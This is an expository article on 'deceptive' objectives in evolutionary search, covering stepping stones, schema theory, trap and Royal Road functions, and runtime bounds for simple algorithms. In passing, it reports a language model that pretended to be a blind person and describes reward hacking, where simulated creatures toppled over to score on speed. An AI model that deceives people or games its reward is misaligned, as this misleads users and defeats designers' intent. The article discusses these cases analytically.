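# Deceptive objectives and missing stepping stones: when pursuing a goal keeps a search from reaching it

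## How can pursuing an objective keep a search from reaching it?

In computer science, a search is a procedure that looks through a set of possible solutions for a good one. Most searches in machine learning pursue an objective, a quantity to raise or lower, and build each new attempt from earlier attempts that scored well. This often works, but it fails when the intermediate solutions between the starting point and the best solution score badly, because a procedure that keeps only the highest scorers discards them and never reaches the best one. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such an objective deceptive. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) that ambitious objectives are especially likely to be deceptive.

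Deception in this sense is a property of the objective and has nothing to do with an AI system lying. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) use both senses in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour. They use "deception" for a language model that pretended to be a blind person, and a few paragraphs later they report the view that objectives for hard tasks are "inherently deceptive".

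### Searching by small changes

A search space is the set of everything a search could find. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) gives the example of all possible images. Nearly all of them look like static, a small share show recognisable things, and a minute share are masterpieces, including some that nobody has painted yet. Nobody can check every image, since there are 2^100, or about 10^30, black-and-white images of just ten by ten dots. So a search moves from one candidate to its neighbours, the candidates that a small change would produce, and uses the objective to decide which of them to keep.

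The objective is called fitness in evolutionary algorithms, reward in reinforcement learning, and loss in supervised learning, where lower is better. A local optimum is a candidate that no small change improves. The global optimum is the best candidate in the whole search space.

An invented example with a single adjustable number, w, shows how pursuing an objective can keep a search from reaching it. Suppose the loss is L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w. This curve has two valleys, separated by a ridge just to the right of zero. The global optimum is near w = −1.04, with a loss of about −0.31, and the bottom of the shallower valley is near w = 0.96, with a loss of about 0.29. A search that starts at w = 0.5 has a loss of 0.71. Every small step that lowers this loss increases w, which takes the search further from the global optimum until it stops near 0.96. The same procedure started from w = −0.5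 finds the global optimum, so whether pursuing the objective succeeds depends partly on where the search begins.

### Picking among mutants and following a gradient

Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks. These networks are layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. For each weight, the algorithm computes how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In the example above, the slope at w = 0.5 is −1.2, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.62 and lowers the loss from 0.71 to 0.56. The same rule applies to a large network, which has millions or billions of weights.

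An evolutionary algorithm holds a population of candidates, scores each one, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the better ones. The alterations are random mutations, often combined with crossover, which mixes parts of two parents. Because the algorithm uses only scores and never computes a slope, it can work with an objective that has no usable slope, such as whether a robot reached a door. A mutation can also carry a candidate past a ridge. From the poor valley at 0.96, a mutation that lowered w by about 2 would land near the bottom of the deeper valley, and selection would keep it. Such lucky mutations are easy to come by when only one number varies, but with thousands of weights, a large random change will usually wreck whatever already worked. In practice, evolutionary algorithms therefore rely mostly on small improvements too.

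Lehman and Stanley use the word "gradient" for both gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms. In their book, they explain it with the children's game of "hot and cold", in which a player hunts for a hidden object while others call out "hotter" or "colder". In this loose sense, a gradient is any measure whose rise or fall suggests the right direction. Gradient descent calculates that direction exactly at its current point, while an evolutionary algorithm estimates it roughly by comparing mutants. Neither method has any information about what lies beyond the next stretch of worse solutions.

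Neuroevolution uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the weights of neural networks, and sometimes their structure. Much of the evidence about deceptive objectives comes from experiments with one neuroevolution method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). NEAT starts with a population of very small networks, and its mutations change weights and add units and connections. It gives each added part a historical marking so that it can match parts with a shared origin when two networks of different shapes produce offspring. A new unit or connection often lowers a network's score at first, so NEAT also groups similar networks into species whose members share their fitness. This gives new structure some generations to adjust before it has to compete with the whole population.

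Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and the environment returns a reward, a number that is higher for better results. The objective is the total reward over time. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Engineers can improve such a policy with gradients or by mutation and selection, so reinforcement learning is a kind of problem that can be approached with different kinds of search.

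### The finger trap

The standard illustration of deception is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube with a finger stuck in each end, which Lehman and Stanley describe in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct way to try to free them, but it doesn't work. The person has to push them further in first, which seems to make matters worse. Anyone who scored each move by how close the fingers were to freedom would reject the one move that leads there.

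The position with the fingers pushed in is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution from which small changes lead to a better one, whatever its own score. An objective is deceptive when local improvements lead away from its best solution, often because the necessary stepping stones score worse than the alternatives. The mug-carrying robot could have the same problem. If it were rewarded for closeness to the sink and a long counter stood in the way, it would get more reward for pressing against the counter than for the first half of any detour around it.

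NEAT uses species to address a small case of the same problem. A network that has just gained a unit is often worse than its parent but may lead to a better one. Stanley and Miikkulainen protect it because selection on score alone would probably eliminate it before its new weights were tuned.

Deception is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the designer did not want. Dharna and colleagues retell a 1994 experiment by Karl Sims, in which simulated creatures evolved under selection for horizontal speed. The creatures became tall and rigid and toppled over, which moved them sideways fast. They scored highly, but the score did not measure what Sims wanted. Lehman and Stanley describe a simulated two-legged robot that earns fitness for distance travelled. Good walking does earn the highest score, but early robots all fall, and the ones that fall furthest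 win. The population therefore gets better at lunging, which probably does not lead to walking. Correcting the definition of success would help in Sims's experiment but not in the robot's, where the objective already describes the right end result.

Dharna and colleagues treat the two problems as similar, which is fair in one respect, since both come from pushing hard on a score. But they call for different remedies, and evidence that systems exploit badly written rewards is not evidence that well-written rewards lack a path to the goal.

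Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. They chose this wording to place the fault in the objective and to stop people from automatically blaming the algorithm. But the wording makes "deception makes searches fail" true by definition. It is also loose enough to include objectives that give no direction, as well as those that mislead. The narrower sense, in which improvements lead the wrong way, can be tested against the objective itself, at least when the best solution is known.

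### How strong is the claim?

Lehman and Stanley's central claim in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) is that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient tends to be about how to reach it. They argue that this is because stepping stones tend not to resemble what they lead to, while a typical objective measures resemblance to the goal. Humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors, so a programme to breed flatworms for human traits would have had no such traits to select.

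A rough calculation, which is not theirs, makes the trend plausible. Suppose an objective ranks each necessary step correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it rises at every step is then 90% for a target one step away, 35% for a target ten steps away, and about half a percent for a target fifty steps away. But the calculation assumes a single route. Where many routes lead to good solutions, a search needs only one along which the objective keeps rising, and a larger space may contain many more routes. Much of the disagreement about deception is over whether a given problem has one route or many.

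"Ambitious" also needs a careful definition, because the claim is empty if the word just means "hard to reach by search". Stanley and Lehman describe ambitious objectives as those whose achievement is anything but certain, which has nearly the same problem. Passages from their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, reproduced in reading notes by FoAM, a network of art and science studios, offer a better definition, in which the solution lies more than one stepping stone away. An experimenter can vary the number of steps and observe how the search is affected.

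The argument comes in three versions, and they need quite different evidence.

**Some objectives mislead a search.** *Abandoning Objectives* states that "some objectives may be unreachable in a reasonable amount of time" by searching for them directly. One clear example is enough to establish this, and genetic algorithm theorists have built test functions, called trap functions, to provide such examples. This claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

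*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* hypothesizes that **most ambitious objectives mislead the search**. Part of the support that Lehman and Stanley offer is historical: natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art have produced remarkable things without any fixed final goal. This is suggestive evidence that searches without a target can produce a lot, but with no control group, it doesn't show how a search with a target would have done given the same time and resources. The claim also depends on how the objective is written down, because one goal can have many scoring rules. Engineers often break a hard task into a series of graded easier ones, and each of those may have a score that rises steadily as the search nears a solution. Lehman and Stanley answer that designing such a series requires knowing the stepping stones beforehand, and that nobody does for ambitious goals,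 but how often that is true is an empirical question.

The 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* goes furthest, arguing that objectives should be dropped. Its abstract, in the University of Central Florida's record, concludes that "the objective obsession has gone too far", and a passage in FoAM's notes says that the best way to achieve greatness is "to have no objective at all". This advice is useful only if an alternative does better. Lehman and Stanley propose novelty search, which selects for behaviour unlike any seen before, but they call it "no panacea". They also suspect that a search can either head for a specific, fairly modest target or turn up many interesting things that nobody asked for, but not both. The second option may not satisfy someone who needs a walking robot. The book itself grants that objectives work well for modest pursuits, such as raising a factory's efficiency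 by 5%.

It is consistent to accept that some objectives mislead and still reject the advice to drop them. Experiments matter most for the claim that most ambitious objectives mislead, since it could be true for some kinds of search and false for others.

### Gradient descent and learned goals

Lehman and Stanley suggest that searching for a fixed objective may limit "even machine learning as a whole". The experiments they report, however, use evolutionary algorithms, while the systems that now dominate AI learn mostly by gradient descent. Much of that training minimises a fixed loss, one whose definition and data distribution do not change during training. Gradient descent on a fixed loss seems as vulnerable to deception as any search can be, because it takes small steps, follows the local slope, and keeps no stock of odd-looking candidates. But it also adjusts an enormous number of weights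 at once, and its loss usually averages over many examples, so getting a few more of them right can lower the loss.

The question also bears on a trained system's learned goal, which is the goal it actually pursues and may differ from the objective its designers trained it on. If the household robot practises only in kitchens where the sink is under a window, it could collect full reward by learning to carry mugs either to sinks or to windows, and the reward alone would not show which it had learned. This gap is separate from the one between the designer's wishes and the reward, since it would remain even if the reward were perfect. Training produces the learned goal through the same small adjustments that produce everything else in the network. The question about gradient descent is therefore both whether a fixed loss can strand or misdirect it, as a fitness function can strand an evolving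 population, and whether the intermediate forms available during training influence which goal the network learns.

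## What makes a function deceptive for a genetic algorithm?

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are usually strings of bits and whose offspring come from crossover as well as mutation. John Holland set out the theory behind it in 1975. Bit strings are simple enough that researchers could write down a function, know its best string in advance, and calculate where selection should push a population. In a 1980 dissertation, A. D. Bethke used this approach to construct functions that lead a genetic algorithm away from the best string. David Goldberg later named these functions deceptive.

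### Schemata and building blocks

A schema (plural schemata) is a pattern that fixes some bits of a string and leaves the rest open. If # marks an open position, 1##0# matches the eight five-bit strings with 1 in first place and 0 in fourth. A schema's order is the number of bits it fixes, so 1##0# has order two. Schemata that fix the same positions compete with each other, so 1##0# has three competitors: 0##0#, 0##1# and 1##1#. A schema's score is the average score of the strings that match it.

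Every string a genetic algorithm scores is a sample of each schema the string matches, so copying good strings copies the patterns in them, even though the algorithm never calculates the schema averages. When strings are selected in proportion to score, the expected number matching a schema is multiplied by the ratio of their average score to the population's average (Stillwell, 2001, in *Studies in Evolutionary Algorithms*). If a pattern's carriers score 50% above average, selection alone should increase their number by half in one generation. Crossover and mutation then destroy some of the copies. Single-point crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps their tails, so it is more likely to break a pattern whose fixed bits lie far apart.

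The building-block hypothesis, due to Holland and Goldberg, holds that genetic algorithms work because the population first settles on short, low-order schemata with high average fitness, and crossover then joins them into longer and better ones. Low-order schemata come first because more strings match them, so the population provides evidence about them earlier. In a random population, about half the strings match 1####, while only about one in 32 matches 11111.

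Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, found no generally accepted definition of deception, but they did find agreement that it involves low-order schemata giving misleading information about the higher-order schemata inside them. They adopted Darrell Whitley's definitions, under which a problem is fully deceptive at some order if all the lower-order competitions lead toward the same wrong pattern. This kind of deception concerns averages over large sets of strings, whereas the finger trap concerned single moves. The two kinds usually occur together, but not always.

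### The minimal deceptive problem

In 1987 Goldberg looked for the smallest function that could mislead in this way. One bit is too few, since there is no lower order to do the misleading, but two are enough. Let 11 be the best string. The first bit misleads if 0# has a higher average than 1#, which means that

f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11).

The second bit cannot also be misleading. That would require f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11), and adding this to the inequality for the first bit gives f(00) > f(11), which contradicts the assumption that 11 is best.

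Suppose the string 11 scores 10, 00 scores 8, 01 scores 5 and 10 scores 0. Strings that start with 0 average 6.5 and strings that start with 1 average 5, so choosing the first bit by its average score would rule out 11, the best string. Goldberg's analysis showed that a genetic algorithm usually reaches 11 on such functions anyway, though he had expected it to struggle. If 01 scores higher than 00, the algorithm reaches 11 from practically any starting population. If 00 scores higher, as here, it can end up at 00, but only when the starting population contains too many copies of 00.

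### A five-bit trap

Trap functions are a more serious obstacle. David Ackley introduced them in 1987, and Kalyanmoy Deb and Goldberg analysed them in *Analyzing Deception in Trap Functions* (1993). The score depends only on the number of ones in the string. It falls over most of the range as that number increases, then climbs past a switching point to the global optimum at all ones. In the usual five-bit version, the score rises only when the fifth one is added, so a string with u ones scores 4 − u if u is less than 5, and 5 if u is 5.

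| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The schema averages follow from this table. Of the 16 strings that match 0####, one scores 4, four score 3, six score 2, four score 1 and one scores 0, for an average of 2. The 16 strings that match 1#### include the global optimum but average only 1.375. The same calculation for higher orders gives these results:

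| Fixed bits | Average if all are 0 | Average if all are 1 | Best mixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.375 | – |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

Zeros win every competition until all five bits are fixed. In a population with equal numbers of all 32 strings, one round of selection raises the share of zeros at each position from 50% to 59%. If crossover then shuffled the bits completely, the all-zeros string would rise from 3.1% of the population to 7.3%, and the all-ones string would fall from 3.1% to 1.1%. Real crossover shuffles less thoroughly, which matters because selection alone would have raised the all-ones string, which has the highest score, to 9.3%. The trap therefore depends both on selection favoring zeros and on crossover breaking up the all-ones string.

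For the function to be deceptive, the best string's score also can't be too high. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) lists inequalities that guarantee deception in functions of this kind. In the five-bit trap, one of them requires the scores for zero ones and one 1 to add up to more than the scores for five ones and four ones. This holds because 4 + 3 is greater than 5 + 0. If the all-ones string scored 8 instead of 5, 1111# would average 4 and beat 0000#, even though removing a one would still raise the score of any string with one to three ones.

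### Joining traps into larger problems

A five-bit trap has only 32 possible strings, so it is easy to check them all. To make a hard problem of any size, researchers join many traps end to end and add their scores. Ten five-bit traps make a 50-bit string with a maximum score of 50, and the all-zeros string scores 40. The deception is bounded because no competition requires more than five bits to be right together. An algorithm that can find and keep the pattern 11111 in each block can assemble the whole solution.

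Climbing by single-bit changes almost never brings all ten blocks to all ones. A hill climber that always takes the largest available improvement gets a block to all ones only if at least four of the block's five bits are ones at the start, which is true of 6 of the 32 possible blocks. The chance that all ten blocks start that way is about one in 19 million.

A genetic algorithm's success depends heavily on where each block's bits sit in the string. Single-point crossover can cut the string in 49 places. If a block's bits are adjacent, only 4 of those cuts separate them. If the bits are ten positions apart, 40 do, and crossover will keep breaking up the pattern the algorithm needs. Forrest and Mitchell point out that deception is strictly a property of how a problem is encoded as bits. A different encoding could in principle remove it, but finding one is usually intractable.

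Deb and colleagues extended the idea of deception to functions with several best strings. In their six-bit example, the best strings are all zeros and all ones, and the 20 strings with exactly three ones are false peaks. Joining two of these six-bit blocks gives a function with 484 peaks, four of which are best strings.

### Royal roads

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) built functions to test whether rewarding intermediate steps is enough to make a search easy. Their strings had 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones earned 8 points, each completed pair of neighbouring blocks earned another 16, each completed half earned another 32, and the full string of ones earned a final 64. Crossover could therefore combine smaller blocks into larger ones and be rewarded at each stage.

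The first results seemed to support the building-block hypothesis. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the optimum over 50 runs, compared with 1,022 without crossover. A hill climber never found it in the equivalent of 2,000 generations. The experimenters then removed the rewards for pairs and halves, expecting the search to slow down, but it took only 427 generations.

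The intermediate rewards had been too strong. A string that completed the first two blocks scored 32, while a string with just one block scored 8, so copies of the higher-scoring string took over the population within a few generations. The zeros elsewhere in that string spread with it, a process known as hitchhiking. Useful blocks that other strings had in those positions became rare or disappeared, and the search had to find them again. Rewarding a stepping stone can therefore remove the material a search needs to reach the next one, at least when the reward is large and selection is strong.

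A simpler function, R1, keeps only the 8 points for each complete block. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on R1, running each algorithm 200 times. All three climbers change one bit at a time but differ in which changes they accept, as Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes*.

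| Algorithm | Rule for accepting a change | Mean evaluations to find the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, crossover and mutation | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent climber | Try every bit and take the largest improvement | Never within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent climber | Take the first improvement found | Never within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation climber | Flip a random bit and keep the result unless it is worse | 6,179 |

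The random-mutation climber was almost ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm, even though the Royal Road function was designed for the genetic algorithm. It beats the other climbers because it accepts changes that leave the score the same. A block with five ones scores no higher than a block with two, so a climber that accepts only improvements soon has no acceptable move and must restart from a new random string. The random-mutation climber can keep changing incomplete blocks until it happens to complete one, and it never loses a completed block. The genetic algorithm also keeps complete blocks, but hitchhiking zeros spread along with them, especially in nearby positions, and slow the discovery of the remaining blocks.

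Crossover could still be useful despite this result. Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that knows which blocks matter and combines them as soon as it finds them. By their formula, it would need only about 700 evaluations on R1. No real algorithm has that information, but the comparison shows how much hitchhiking slows the search. They then tested a 128-bit function with much smaller rewards for each new level. On this function, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the random-mutation climber, though neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Which method does better depends on details such as population size and reward strength, even on functions that experimenters designed to favour one of them.

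### Difficulty without deception

A genetic algorithm is slow to solve R1, although none of R1's schemata mislead it. Forrest and Mitchell studied another such case, a family of functions from Reiko Tanese's 1989 dissertation. Each function is a sum of 32 terms. In the version they examined most closely, each term depends on eight of the string's 32 bits. The term adds or subtracts a fixed weight, depending on whether the number of ones among those eight bits is odd or even.

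Neither a genetic algorithm nor a hill climber found a string with the maximum score in 20 runs. The best strings the genetic algorithm found averaged 88% of the maximum, and the hill climber's averaged 95%. Goldberg suspected that the functions were deceptive. Forrest and Mitchell proved that they cannot be fully deceptive, because in every competition at least one of the schemata tied for first place contains a string with the maximum score.

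They found two other causes, the main one being overlap. With 32 terms of eight bits each, every bit belongs to about eight terms, so a change that satisfies one term is likely to break others. When they spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, each bit belonged to about two, and the genetic algorithm found the optimum in 19 of 20 runs. The second cause was a lack of information. Flipping one bit turns an odd count into an even one, so a schema that fixes fewer than eight bits has the same average fitness as its competitors, and crossover has no good small pieces to combine. Removing crossover made no significant difference. The algorithm still succeeded in 17 of 20 runs on the longer strings, and the hill climber succeeded every time.

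Forrest and Mitchell's objection is partly about terminology. Researchers had been calling deceptive problems "GA-hard" and all others "GA-easy", and Forrest and Mitchell could show that both labels sometimes fail. A slightly deceptive problem can be easy, and sampling error or a large number of local optima can make a problem without deception hard. Jones and Forrest later reported, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, that a statistic relating score to distance from the optimum classified several such cases correctly. Forrest and Mitchell also doubted that missing the single best string should always count as failure, because in some deceptive problems the second-best string is nearly as good and would be sufficient for many applications.

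### Do schema averages predict what a population does?

John Grefenstette's *Deception Considered Harmful* (1993) argues that the theory rests on a false assumption, which he called the static building-block hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a population converges on the schema with the best static average fitness. The definitions of deception use these averages, which weight every string matching a schema equally. But a running genetic algorithm has only the strings in its population, and after the first generation these are no longer an even sample.

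In one of his counterexamples, a string scores 2 if it begins with 111, 1 if it begins with 0, and 0 otherwise. Strings that begin with 0 average 1, while strings that begin with 1 average 0.5, because a quarter of them score 2 and the rest score 0. The static hypothesis therefore predicts that the population will converge on 0 in the first position.

Without crossover and mutation, selection in proportion to score is simple enough to work out by hand. In a large random population, half the strings begin with 0 and score 1, an eighth begin with 111 and score 2, and the rest score nothing. After one round, two thirds of the population begins with 0 and one third begins with 111, so strings beginning with 0 have gained share, as their higher static average predicts. But the static average for strings beginning with 1 no longer applies, because selection has removed the zero-scoring strings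 that lowered it. Every remaining string that begins with 1 scores 2, so the share of these strings rises to a half in the next round, then to two thirds, then to 80%, and the population converges on 111.

The same thing happens in Goldberg's two-bit problem. With the scores used earlier, one round of selection eliminates the string 10. The strings that begin with 1 then have an average score of 10, compared with about 6.8 for those that begin with 0. This helps explain why the problem was easier than Goldberg expected.

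Even in the five-bit trap, one generation of selection alone narrowly reverses the misleading comparison. Stillwell shows that a schema's expected average after such a generation is the sum of its strings' squared scores divided by the sum of their scores. This gives 80/32, or 2.50, for 0#### and 56/22, or 2.55, for 1####. In practice, the trap remains effective because crossover breaks up 11111 or because the population never contained it. Without that string, the average for 1#### after selection is only 1.82.

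Static averages can also fail in the opposite direction. Take a 30-bit trap in which a string with u ones scores 29 − u, except that the all-ones string scores a billion. That score raises the average of every schema containing the all-ones string above the averages of all competing schemata, so the function is not deceptive by the schema definition. But there are about 1.07 billion possible strings, and a random population of a thousand has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including the best one. Without it, selection favors strings with fewer ones. For a population of that size, the scores of the strings it is likely to sample predict where it will go far better than averages dominated by a string it has almost no chance of containing.

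## Is a misleading slope a different obstacle from a flat plateau?

The five-bit trap's scores lead a search the wrong way, while an incomplete block of the Royal Road function R1 gives it no direction. Running the same algorithm on different functions shows how much this difference matters. Theorists often use the (1+1) EA, the simplest evolutionary algorithm. It keeps one parent string of n bits and makes one child per step by flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n. The child replaces the parent unless it scores worse.

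### Four test functions

In all four functions below, the score depends only on u, the number of ones, and the best string is all ones.

| Function | Score of a string with u ones |
|---|---|
| OneMax | u |
| Needle | 1 if u = n, otherwise 0 |
| Jump with gap k | u + k if u ≤ n − k or u = n, otherwise n − u |
| Full trap | n if u = n, otherwise n − 1 − u |

OneMax is a steady slope, and Needle is a plateau except at one string. Jump is a slope with a valley near the top. With n = 20 and k = 3, its score rises to 20 at 17 ones, drops to 2 at 18 ones and 1 at 19, then rises to 23 at the optimum. The full trap extends the five-bit trap to the whole string.

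### How long the search takes

On OneMax, a search with i zeros left can improve by flipping one of those zeros and nothing else. The chance of this is (i/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which for n = 20 is about i/53. The expected wait is therefore about 53/i steps, and the waits from ten zeros down to one add up to about 155 steps.

Jump begins in the same way, but the search stops improving at 17 ones. Any child with 18 or 19 ones scores far worse than its parent, so the algorithm discards it. The only way forward is to flip all three remaining zeros in one step and leave the other 17 bits alone. For a gap of k bits, the chance is

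(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k).

The second factor stays above 1/e (about 0.37), so the expected wait is at most e·n^k and grows in proportion to n^k for any fixed k. With n = 20 and k = 3, the chance is about one in 19,000.

On Needle, every child scores the same as its parent until the search finds the optimum, so the algorithm accepts every move and wanders at random. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derived an exact formula for the expected time, which gives about 1.67 million steps for n = 20. Guessing random strings would take an average of 2^20, or about 1.05 million, guesses. The algorithm is slower mainly because about 36% of its children are copies of their parents.

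On the full trap, the search almost always follows the slope to all zeros. From there it must flip all 20 bits at once, which has a probability of 1/20^20.

| Function | Order of expected time | Steps for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OneMax | n log n | about 160 |
| Jump, k = 3 | n^3 | about 19,000 |
| Needle | 2^n | about 1.7 million |
| Full trap | n^n | about 10^26 |

In *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* (2002), Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved the runtime orders for Jump and the trap. They also showed that the (1+1) EA needs at most n^n steps on average to optimize any function on n bits. Doerr explains their argument in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020): any parent produces the optimum with probability at least n^−n. The full trap is therefore about as hard as a function can be for this algorithm.

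### When misdirection is worse than no direction

At a billion strings a second, a search that follows the objective would need about two milliseconds on Needle and three billion years on the trap. Random guessing would take about a million steps on either function, so following the objective on the trap is about 10^20 times slower than guessing at random.

The misleading slope leads the search to the string furthest from the optimum and keeps it there, because every child closer to the optimum scores worse. A search on Needle is also usually far from the optimum, at about ten bits, but it can move freely and will eventually wander close.

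Misdirection isn't always worse than a flat plateau, though. Jump with a gap of three is much easier than Needle, and a gap of four takes only about 360,000 steps. With a gap of five, Jump takes about 7 million steps, more than Needle. On strings of 100 bits, Jump becomes harder than Needle only at a gap of about 15.

The same is true of traps joined end to end. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) gives an upper bound of order (ln m)·(mk)^k for the (1+1) EA on m traps of k bits each. For a 50-bit string made of ten five-bit traps, the calculation behind that bound gives roughly 3 billion steps, while a 50-bit Needle would take about 2 × 10^15. The number of bits that must change together matters more than whether the function is deceptive.

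### Matching remedies to obstacles

**Drift** means accepting changes that leave the score the same, as the random-mutation climber did on R1. It can help a search cross a plateau, but how well it works depends on the plateau's shape. Doerr and Kelley note that on thin plateaus, where the search can only move back and forth along a line, the expected crossing time is at most proportional to the square of the plateau's length. On Needle, the plateau extends in n directions and the time is exponential. Drift does not help a search at the bottom of the full trap, because no other string has the same score. On Jump, it moves the search among the 1,140 strings with 17 ones, but all of them are three bits from the optimum.

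A search can also take **larger steps**. In *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) showed that the best mutation rate for Jump is close to k/n. For n = 20 and k = 3, this cuts the wait at the gap from 19,000 steps to about 4,700. But using this rate requires knowing k, and a rate that is off by even a small constant factor causes a slowdown exponential in k. They instead drew a new mutation rate at every step from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large values are uncommon but not negligible. With a gap of eight, this was at least 2,000 times as fast as the standard rate at every string length they tested from 20 to 150 bits.

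Heavy-tailed mutation also lowers the worst case from n^n to about n^β·2^n, where β is a constant slightly above 1 that sets how rare large steps are. For 20 bits and β = 1.5, this is a drop from 10^26 to around 10^8, ignoring constant factors, which is still worse than random guessing. Larger steps can undo most of the harm of a misleading slope, but they don't provide the direction that the objective lacks.

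Restarts help when a reasonable share of starting points lead to the best solution, as in the two-valley example with a single adjustable number. On the full trap, only one or two starts in a million would reach the optimum, so at 150 steps per attempt, restarting would take about 10^8 steps. That is again faster than waiting at all zeros. On Jump with a gap of three, restarts would be a mistake, because nearly every new attempt would climb back to 17 ones and face the same gap.

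A search that accepts worse solutions can still take a very long time to cross a valley. The Metropolis algorithm flips one random bit at a time and accepts a child that is worse by δ with probability e^(−δ/T), where T is an adjustable setting called the temperature. The valley in Jump is deep and slopes back toward the local optimum, and *How the Move Acceptance Hyper-Heuristic Copes With Local Optima* (2023) reports a proof that Metropolis has at least a constant chance of needing exponential time on Jump, whatever the temperature.

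Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* that Metropolis is slower than the (1+1) EA on most Cliff functions, even at the best temperature. Cliff might be expected to suit Metropolis better, because its score drops once and then rises all the way to the optimum, so the search has to accept only one bad move. A 20-bit example with the drop between 17 and 18 ones shows part of the reason it is slow. A search that has just accepted the drop has 18 ones and two zeros, so nine out of ten single-bit flips take it straight back, and it accepts them because they raise the score. Metropolis is faster than comparable evolutionary algorithms, by a factor of roughly n, on a function with two-bit deceptive blocks, where a strictly better string is never more than two flips away.

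The last option is to **reshape the objective**. Frequency fitness assignment replaces each score with the number of times the search has encountered it, and favours rare scores. The full trap is OneMax with the scores relabelled, which doesn't affect a method that only counts how often each score appears. In *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020), 3,333 runs on the trap gave almost exactly the same running times as runs on OneMax. The method needs scores that differ along the way, even if they are in the wrong order. On Needle, every string but one has the same score, so counting scores does not guide the search.

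### What selection for diversity can and cannot do

On Jump, a population spread across the plateau of local optima can reach the global optimum through crossover. Suppose two parents each have 17 ones and three zeros, with the zeros in different places. The parents differ in six positions, and at each of these exactly one parent has the required 1. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so it gets all six right with probability 1/64. Mutation then leaves the child unchanged about 36% of the time, for an overall chance of about one in 180. For a gap of size k, crossover between such parents succeeds with probability 4^−k, regardless of string length.

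The hard part is proving that the population becomes diverse enough. Jansen and Wegener proved in 2002 that it does, but only if crossover is unrealistically rare. *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) allows much more frequent crossover, in an algorithm where each pair of parents produces several competing children. It shows that drift along the plateau brings the population close to maximum diversity, even though the algorithm never selects for diversity. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) had already proved that some diversity persists for a time exponential in the population size.

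Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, added explicit selection for diversity by favouring the two most distant strings as parents. For a suitable population size, they proved an expected time of order k·4^k·n·log n on Jump. The best known bound for similar algorithms with frequent crossover and no such mechanism is of order n^(k−1) for larger gaps. Crossover helps to build diversity here, although theorists had generally expected it to do the opposite. Mutation occasionally produces a pair further apart than any before, and crossover then creates more pairs at that distance, which makes the gain harder to lose. The difference between the two bounds probably overstates the practical benefit, because Opris and colleagues point to experiments in which ordinary genetic algorithms solved Jump much faster than the n^(k−1) bound suggests.

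Jump is also an easy test for crossover. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that exploiting crossover usually reduces diversity, because copies of the successful child take over the population. On Jump, the first successful crossover ends the run, so this loss never occurs. On a problem with several gaps, the population would have to rebuild its diversity after each one. The full trap is even harder for crossover, because its local optimum is a single string, and a population that has settled there has no diversity to recombine.

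Keeping a diverse population on the trap requires protecting low-scoring solutions. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, does this by dividing solutions into cells according to a chosen feature and storing the best one found in each cell. A new solution is compared only with the one stored in its own cell, and if that cell is empty, the new solution is kept whatever its score.

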